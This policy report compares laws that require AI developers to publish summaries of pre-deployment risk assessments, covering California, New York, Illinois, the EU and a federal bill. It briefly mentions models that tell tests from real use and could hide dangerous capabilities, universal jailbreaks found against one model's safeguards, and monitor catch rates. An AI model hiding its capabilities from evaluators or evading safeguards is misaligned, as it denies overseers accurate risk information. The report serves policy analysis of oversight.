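# Mandatory public summaries of pre-deployment risk assessments for AI models that generate media or automate work

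## Risk assessments, public summaries and the documents that resemble them

A mandatory public summary of a pre-deployment risk assessment is a short document that an AI developer must by law publish when it releases a model. In it the developer states which harms it looked for, what it found and why it went ahead. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and deploys, or releases, it by making it available to people outside the organisation. California already has a roughly similar duty and the European Union has a looser one, but both cover only the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's covers only catastrophes. The proposal discussed here would extend the duty to models that can generate media, or do paid work, at large scale.

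### From training to release

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text, images or video, adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to reduce errors in its output. They then use shorter rounds of training to teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Engineers build a product around the model, with filters, usage limits and perhaps tools such as a web browser. Finally, the company releases it, either as a service it runs itself or by letting anyone download the weights.

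According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the initial run and from extra computing power when the model is used. A developer that assesses an early version, then trains it further or gives it more computing power for each answer, will therefore release a different system from the one it assessed.

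The risk assessment has to reach a conclusion before the model is released. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with EU law, describes the process in detail. The developer first lists the harms that could stem from the model. For each one, it gathers background evidence (incident records, forecasts, the research literature), tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates the risk. It then compares the estimate with criteria it has already written down and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Developers who sign the code must complete the full process at least once before the model goes on the market, and they also run lighter tests throughout the model's life.

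Testing is only one part of a risk assessment, which also covers how harm could occur, an estimate of the risk and the resulting decision. Good testing requires elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, because a capability that nobody tried hard to find looks the same as one the model lacks. Evaluators compare the model's full capabilities without safeguards to what it can do when safeguards are in place. The risk that remains with safeguards is called the residual risk.

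Even careful assessments have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The report adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability. Assessments also become outdated. Under the European Commission's code, a developer has to revisit its conclusions if, for example, the model gains new tools, customers start to use it in a materially different way, or a serious incident occurs.

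Developers sometimes use a model internally before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models for AI research inside the company, and that outsiders see little of this. A duty that applies only to external deployment doesn't cover this internal use.

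### Who writes what, and for whom

Seven documents turn up in debates about disclosure, and people often use their names loosely.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone, including regulators | Ahead of any particular model, with later revisions |
| Risk assessment | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The people in the company who decide on release | During development, with a conclusion before release |
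| Public summary | The developer | Anyone | On or before release day, if the law sets a date |
| Regulator report | The developer | A public authority | Around release, or at regular intervals |
| Model card | The developer | Mainly engineers and researchers | Usually with the release |
| System card | The developer | Customers, researchers, journalists | Usually with the release |
| Audit report | An independent auditor | The company's board and executives; the public gets a shorter version | After the audit |

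A safety framework describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework contains no findings about any particular model, but it matters to readers of a public summary because it records what the company meant by "acceptable" before the results came in. Some frameworks also contain promises about publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve of them, quotes OpenAI's commitment to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying, which together are very nearly a voluntary public summary. Google DeepMind's framework named the capabilities the company tracks but, according to the same comparison, contained no commitment to tell the public about its risk assessments.

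Model cards and system cards are harder to tell apart. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine and an AI system to the car built around it. A model card briefly describes the model's purpose, performance and responsible use. A system card covers the whole system, including the software around the model, the safeguards and the system's known weaknesses.

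A document's name is a poor guide to whether it summarizes a risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. But the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of how developers document their models, found sections on safety evaluations in Google's documentation for Gemini 3. It also found technical information in more than 90% of the 100 model cards it covered, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. A card can therefore contain a full summary of a risk assessment or none at all. The distinguishing feature of a public summary is that it reports the developer's decision that the risks were low enough, based on the evidence presented.

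A report to a regulator draws on the same assessment as the public summary but is much more detailed. Developers who follow the European Commission's code give the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, every relevant test result, an explanation of how they ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. They also describe the conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. The public version needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The public therefore relies on officials to read the full report carefully. Charnock and colleagues, who sort what developers should disclose about internal use into capabilities, usage, safety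 mitigations and governance, likewise expect some of this information to go into system cards and some into private reports to regulators.

The audit report is the only one of the seven that the developer doesn't control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party checks whether an organisation's claims are accurate or whether it meets the relevant standards. The report covers the audit's scope, how much confidence readers can place in it, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid.

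Their paper also argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most capable systems, because many of the details are rightly confidential, the rest take expertise to interpret, and a company that reports on itself is assessing its own work. Anyone who favours public summaries has to answer this argument. They seem right that summaries are not enough on their own. But their argument is weaker as a reason to do without summaries, since much of an auditor's work is verifying a developer's claims, and a mandatory summary would require the developer to make some.

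### Two invented models

Two examples make the choices more concrete. Both are invented: neither model exists, and their numbers describe no real company.

One is a video generator from a mid-sized firm that turns a typed description into a short clip. The firm trained it with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold above which the US laws in question treat a general model as a "frontier model". It produces 20 million clips a day.

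The other is an office agent that a large laboratory trained above that line. A customer connects it to the company's email, files and spreadsheets, and it completes clerical and analytical tasks, such as reconciling invoices or compiling a weekly sales report, without anyone watching the intermediate steps.

A fair amount of the video generator's risk assessment is arithmetic. Suppose it receives 20 million requests a day, one in a thousand seeks a sexual clip of a real person who hasn't consented, and the firm's filters stop 99% of those. Each day there are 20,000 such requests, and 200 get through. The firm can test the filters before release, but it has to guess the mix of requests until real users arrive. If the summary included these figures, readers could, for example, compare them with a rival's or with what turns up online six months later.

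The office agent is harder to assess. The laboratory can measure how often the agent completes a task or makes a mistake that nobody catches. It cannot test in advance how many employers will stop hiring clerks, because that depends on wages, managers and competitors as much as on the model. General evidence is of limited help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms from AI-generated media now have robust empirical support, but economists still disagree about the size of the effect on jobs. The research the report reviewed, all from before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations exposed to AI.

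The rest of this report is about whether the law should require a public summary for either release and, if so, what it should summarize. Legislators can't answer that in one go.

### Coverage, content and timing

Lawmakers who require public summaries of risk assessments have to decide which models the requirement covers, what the developer must say, and when and where it must say it. A law can be strict on one of these choices and lax on another.

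Which models a law covers depends on its trigger, which could be computing power, the developer's revenue, the number of users or the model's capabilities. Existing laws rely mainly on computing power and company size, so California's statute does not cover the video generator, however many clips it produces.

The office agent falls inside it, but the laboratory could comply in full with California's law, SB 53, without mentioning unnoticed errors or clerical jobs. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. Smaller frontier developers, with annual revenue of $500 million or less, do not have to publish these summaries. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they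 have to publish such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

A law can require a risk assessment before release but allow its summary to be published on release day, or set no date for the summary. Signatories to the European Commission's code must finish the full assessment before the model goes on the market, but they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for it. California requires the summary "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the laboratory could put the office agent and its summary online at the same time.

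Requiring a summary on release day still does some good. It pushes the developer to finish the assessment, since it can't honestly summarise results it doesn't have, and it lets customers read the summary before they sign a contract. A later deadline would lose most of these benefits. If the law gave the video firm 30 days' grace, users would make 600 million clips before anyone outside the company could read about the risks.

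A summary published on release day gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. How much that matters depends largely on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs its model as a service can withdraw it or tighten the filters, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded. The case for publishing some days in advance is therefore much stronger for models with downloadable weights. Advance publication has drawbacks, chiefly delay and the early disclosure of product plans to competitors.

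Developers often give a few outsiders access to a model before its general release, so "release" also needs a definition. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. On a plain reading, the laboratory could let outside testers use the office agent for months without publishing anything, but a preview for a handful of paying customers would trigger the duty to publish.

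Legislators also have to decide where developers must publish their summaries. SB 53 requires each developer to post the document clearly and conspicuously on its own website. This costs little and may be enough when the law covers only a few companies. If the duty extended to every mid-sized firm with a popular video model, a single public register would make it much easier to see which firms had published nothing.

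## What current laws require developers to publish before release

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report with each release. New York and Illinois have passed similar statutes, and a bill in the US Congress would create a national version. The European Union combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Anyone drafting a law on models that generate media or automate work would probably start from the wording of these measures, so it matters what they require and where they let developers disclose little.

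### SB 53's two lists

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, explains the law's rationale. AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can check their claims.

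The duty to publish at release is in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, and it consists of two lists. The basic one applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. As Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces it, the developer's "transparency report" must contain:

- the developer's website
- a way for a member of the public to contact the developer
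- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on using it

A competent employee could complete the list in a morning, and none of its items concerns risk. The fifth item is the closest the report comes to covering media generation. A developer whose frontier model made video would have to list video as an output but would not have to say more about it.

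Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements

Suppose the laboratory with the office agent tested whether the agent could carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. The laboratory might report in its summary that it ran the test, that the agent fell below the danger threshold in the company's framework, that an outside firm repeated some of the work, and that a safety committee reviewed the results. The statute sets no minimum length and doesn't require scores, so four sentences covering these points might be enough.

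Neither list includes the developer's reason for going ahead with release. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the transparency report doesn't have to explain how that review turned out for a particular model. Readers can infer the decision from the model's release, but not the reasoning. If the framework promises a written justification, some of it might appear in the report under the "other steps" item.

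The summaries also depend on a framework that the developer writes itself. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to security for the model's weights, but the company decides what the thresholds are. If the framework lacks detail, the summary will too. However, a large developer must comply with its published framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

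The same duty applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. SB 53 does not define that phrase but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to qualify. If the laboratory gave the office agent access to a customer's bank account six months after launch, for example, its own criteria would largely determine whether it published a new report.

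Developers can meet the law's requirement by including the information in a larger publication, such as a system card or model card. This keeps costs down for companies that already publish cards. However, readers may have to search a very long document for the four summaries, since the law requires no common headings or order.

Large developers also assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public doesn't see those assessments. The developers send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

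### False statements and fines

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans also cover statements made outside the transparency report, so an executive's claim in a speech could break the law.

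There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested an office agent carefully but reached the wrong conclusion has probably not broken the law, while one that sincerely believed a careless estimate might have. Some exception of this kind seems necessary because risk assessments involve forecasts, and punishing every wrong forecast would encourage developers to predict as little as possible.

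Under the statute as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a smaller share for larger companies.

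The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the seven basic items and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no fine for breaking either rule. This gap looks minor today because few small firms train models above the computing threshold. It would be serious in a law on media generators, where a typical developer would be a mid-sized video firm.

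No clause requires an official to read transparency reports when they are published. The Attorney General would probably learn of a false summary from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. Those employees often know what the tests found, so this is a more useful check on the summaries than one might expect from the size of the fine. A similar law for models that generate media or automate work would need to protect different staff, such as the people who test content filters.

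### New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar enough that a developer with documents prepared for California would have done much of the work for the other two. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups them as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and both require developers to publish a report at release. They differ mostly in what happens afterwards. Under the RAISE Act, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation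 and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, Tam reports in *United States*, a survey of these laws for the law firm Baker McKenzie. This goes further than California, which leaves compliance checks to its Attorney General and to whistleblowers. But the audits are not timed to model releases. If a developer published a misleading summary in February, an auditor might not look at it until the following winter, after customers had used the model for most of a year.

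Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut's version, as Tam describes it, concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Utah considered a broader law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, plus a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The child protection plan would have depended partly on a product's audience and covered everyday harm as well as catastrophe. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

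### The European Union: binding duties, optional publication

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose systemic risk, four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't require them to publish the risk assessment or the results of the other work.

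The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Lawmakers could have required a similar summary of risk, but left that to the European Commission's Code of Practice.

Measure 10.2 of the code requires publication only "if and insofar as necessary". The developer makes the first judgement about whether it is necessary, and a laboratory that has already given the AI Office a full report can argue that officials have what they need. But a customer deciding whether to connect the office agent to its email could reduce the risk by limiting the agent's permissions, and it can do so only if it knows what went wrong in testing. It's not obvious that the AI Office would accept that this makes publication necessary.

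The measure also excuses developers from publishing a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one whose risks are no greater than those of a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. Companies therefore don't have to publish a new summary for each small update. Copying this rule for media generation would be risky. A new version of a video generator might be no more capable than the old one but cost a tenth as much to run, and users might make ten times as many clips. If the filters failed at the same rate, users would produce ten times as many harmful clips, and the developer would not have to publish a new summary.

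The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in some other way that they do. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far stronger penalty than California's. But the fine is for breaching the Act's duties, so a developer that had assessed its model thoroughly, reported to the AI Office and decided in good faith that no public summary was necessary would face little risk of one.

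California's duty to publish is definite but backed by weak penalties, whereas the EU has strong penalties and it is uncertain whether developers must publish. When a large laboratory sells the same model in both places, Europeans can read its California report online. California's rule doesn't help them with a European developer that never releases its model in California.

Another part of the AI Act puts the duty on "deployers", its term for organisations that use AI systems. Public bodies, and some private ones, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow and how people will supervise the system. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database, most of which is public, and include a summary of the assessment's findings.

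If a city council used the office agent to rank job applicants, for example, it might have to publish such a summary. These high-risk rules do not yet apply, but they are a useful precedent because the council, unlike the laboratory, knows who is applying and what the software will decide. The assessment would cover how the system treats applicants, but not whether the council planned to employ fewer clerks.

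### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026, is the most developed attempt to put these duties into US federal law. LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that borrows heavily from California's SB 53. Its July text would require a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Six of the report's eleven items repeat SB 53's basic list. Another describes any substantial modification, and the remaining four cover risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework.

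The federal proposal would improve on California's law in several ways. Developers would have to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that a researcher could compare fifty summaries without copying text by hand. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prescribe the format and would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Because the summaries cover assessments done under those frameworks, the requirements would stop a company from putting less in its summary by writing a vaguer framework.

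The bill also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. Giving the office agent access to bank accounts could well qualify.

The bill's four risk items appear to apply to every frontier developer, but they refer to a framework that only large developers have to write, so a smaller developer might have nothing to report under them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the report as covering the model's capabilities, but the bill's list has no such item. For a law on media or work, a capabilities item would be the most important entry, because it's where a developer would disclose how convincing its clips are or how many office tasks its agent completes unaided.

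A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone the public report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. The Under Secretary would still receive the report at the time of the confidential release.

Enforcement would be considerably tougher under the federal bill than under California's law. Both set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but the bill would count each day as a separate violation and apply the penalty to frontier developers of any size. A developer that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the bill, compared with at most $1 million in California if a court there treated the delay as one violation. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order compliance.

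The federal bill's ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only the report itself, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. California's ban covers public statements generally and doesn't require the state to prove that the company knew. Proving what a developer knew is much harder than proving that a summary was wrong and unreasonable, so on this point the federal bill would make summaries less reliable.

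Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with their frameworks. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, they would publish a high-level summary of its findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary would maintain a public list of registered large developers. Readers could use the list to identify companies that had published nothing, although it would not collect the risk summaries in one place.

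Congress has not passed the bill, and its text is still changing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. That month's elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Trahan has been reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan released a section-by-section outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).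 If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Would federal law override the states?

The main change in Trahan's outline concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate people and companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the clause was aimed at.

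The July clause seems to allow the proposal in this report. Its definition of risk transparency covers disclosures about how developers manage and test for catastrophic risks, and about model characteristics that affect those risks. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover a state law requiring a summary of job losses or of how often a video generator produces sexual images of real people. But a state that put catastrophic and ordinary risks into a single summary would invite a lawsuit over the whole document, so states that want to require disclosure of both would be safer passing separate laws.

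An earlier proposal would have threatened such a law much more. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the broader package from which the FRONTIER Act came. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, notes that it contained a three-year preemption clause. As Saxena describes it, the clause would have covered what developers do before deployment, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Pre-deployment risk assessments would almost by definition have fallen under it. Trahan's office said that the clause would reach a California law requiring public summaries of training data and parts of the state's watermarking law for AI-generated content. These are the two existing rules most like a public summary for media models.

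Under the November outline, states could keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones, but federal law would override weaker rules. It can be hard to tell which of two disclosure laws is more protective. California's false-statement ban is broader than the July bill's, but California's fines are lower and its law has no machine-readable format. Whether California's law counts as more protective may depend on whether a court compares whole statutes or individual clauses, so Congress should specify which.

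Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported a debate on 1 December about whether federal law should override state AI rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety with the states.

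Schruers's argument is fairly weak as applied to SB 53 and similar laws, because they cover a few very large companies and require similar documents, which a developer can post once on its website. His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Schruers's argument is stronger for a law that also covers media generators, because a mid-sized video firm has fewer lawyers and each state could define "synthetic media" differently. Supporters of covering media generators therefore have more reason than supporters of frontier laws to want a common federal format, even if they want states to be free to add to it.

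The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But it asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill overrode state laws immediately, readers could go without much of what SB 53 now gives them during that period.

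### California's November recommendations

California may change its law first. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency and a panel of four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

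SB 53 now requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and "not at all" is a lawful answer. Making outside testing compulsory would matter most to public summaries, because developers would then have to describe actual testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel suggested having officials assign evaluations to auditors, because auditors who depend on AI companies for future work feel pressure to stay on good terms with them. The panel also recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

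Neither the governor's list nor CalMatters' longer one includes a recommendation on generated media or jobs. The closest recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This automation does work that engineers would otherwise do, but the panel's concern is that people could lose control of the technology. The requirement would not affect an office agent that replaced clerks.

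California regulates AI-generated media and employment elsewhere. The announcement mentions existing state laws on deepfakes and workers, and the Governor of California (2026) signed an executive order on AI and the workforce in May. The state seems to treat catastrophic risk as a matter for model developers, and media and employment as subjects for other laws. There is a reasonable case for this division in employment, since an employer usually decides whether an agent replaces anyone. It is harder to defend for media generation, where the developer controls the filters that block harmful clips.

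Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted a bill and that he wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Anyone who wants California's summaries to cover media or labour risks can therefore try to amend the bill, but probably has little time.

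### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the public gets | Timing | Main readers | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries on catastrophic risk | Before or at release | Anyone; a state office gets summaries on internal use | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
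| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and a release report close to California's | Before or at release | Anyone; a state office gets incident reports | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety and transparency disclosures similar to California's | Audits every year | Anyone; independent auditors | Includes annual compliance audits | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
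| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | High-level results and safeguards, where "necessary" | No deadline for the summary | The AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary | Commission fines for breaches of the Act; the code itself is voluntary | Act's duties on these models in force; code open to signatories |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Summary of a public authority's findings, in an EU database | Before the authority uses the system | Anyone, for most entries | National authorities | Does not yet apply |
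| US FRONTIER Act, July text | Eleven items, including risk assessments and results; a yearly audit summary | Before or at release; audit summary within 30 days of the audit report | Anyone; the Under Secretary gets more | Federal and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Not passed; revision under way |
| California's November recommendations | Computing power used to automate AI development, among other safety disclosures | Not specified in the announcement | The state and independent testers | Licensed auditors and emergency shutdown orders | Recommendations; the administration has drafted a bill |

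## Voluntary model cards and system cards, and what a legal duty changes

SB 53 lets a developer put the required items in a model card or system card instead of writing a separate report. The large laboratories were publishing such cards before any statute required them. The law's effect therefore depends on what the cards already contain and on what a company risks if a card is wrong.

### From the model card to the thirty-page system card

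Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the model card in 2019, and *AI Transparency Atlas* still treats their proposal as the baseline for newer documents. The proposal did not lead to a common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in 100 model cards and the documentation of five leading models. Developers used 97 different headings for usage instructions and 52 for evaluation methods.

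The leading developers also emphasise different things. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 covers training data, architecture and sustainability alongside safety tests, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack. Meta's for Llama 4 includes the model's environmental footprint. OpenAI's for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety evaluations of the five, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 is the most detailed, even including an assessment of the model's welfare. Anyone comparing the five on a single risk would have to search for equivalent passages and might not find them.

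OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, dated 5 February 2026, is a good example of a long system card, at about thirty pages. The model writes and runs code over long tasks, so it is similar to the office agent. The card first reports tests of whether the model produces content that OpenAI forbids, though the company doubts that these tests reflect the real risks of a coding tool. It then describes the limits built into the product, such as having no internet access by default, and some training to stop the model from destroying users' work. The rest, well over half of the card, assesses severe risks under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

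The card's section on destroying users' work comes closest to covering the everyday mistakes that would worry the office agent's customers. An instruction as mild as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete files. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built a new test to check whether the training had worked. SB 53 requires none of this, because losing a folder falls far short of a catastrophe. The card has no section on employment.

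In the severe-risk part, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, its first such rating at a launch. The High rating is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had this capability.

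One of those tests, Cyber Range, puts a model in a simulated network with 15 attack scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. Irregular, a security firm, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attack challenges, and the model solved none of them.

Even with this much detail, the figures are easy to misread. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a pass is weak evidence of reliability. The card also gives another earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, a combined score of 47%, compared with 80% for the new one. The 47% can be reproduced only by counting four scenarios with no recorded result as failures. On the 11 scenarios that do have a result, the older model passed 64% and the new one 91%, a smaller improvement than the headline percentages suggest.

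OpenAI was frank about the weaknesses in its safeguards. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (techniques that consistently get past the protections) and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's automated monitor caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous responses, but about three in four of the responses it flagged were false alarms.

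OpenAI calls this section a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The section names the internal group that found the safeguards sufficient, explains why the company accepted the remaining risk, and lists six further areas of residual risk, including criminals who get past the identity checks by deception. This is close to what the proposal would make mandatory, and it includes the reason for going ahead, which SB 53 does not require. One weakness is that the testers attacked safeguards on earlier GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model could change some results, though it expected the differences to be small.

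### How researchers have graded the cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* graded the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points, and critical risk, which covers topics such as cyberattacks and child safety, counts for 20. For each item, software searched the web for evidence. Three language models then separately classified the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority classification determined the result. Grading all 50 models cost less than $3.

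xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models together lost 148 points for saying too little about deception, 124 for hallucinations (confident false answers) and 116 for child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so the most they could have lost on any one was 200. Developers therefore gave up nearly three-quarters of the marks available for documenting whether their models deceive people, and more than half of those for child safety.

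These scores measure whether a developer wrote something down, so a detailed account of a badly run test could earn full marks. Some of the low marks may be unfair, since the sample included vision models, and tests for deception make little sense for software that only labels photographs. The scale doesn't suit a public summary well. It gives four points to risk mitigation, one fewer than to hardware, software and energy use, and none to the developer's reasons for release.

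The researchers also looked at 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The bigger problem there was that entries were often superficial, though about 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias. Only one of the percentages the researchers give is clearly below half (interpretability, at about 20%), so their claim that safety-critical categories often fall under 50% seems a little harsh.

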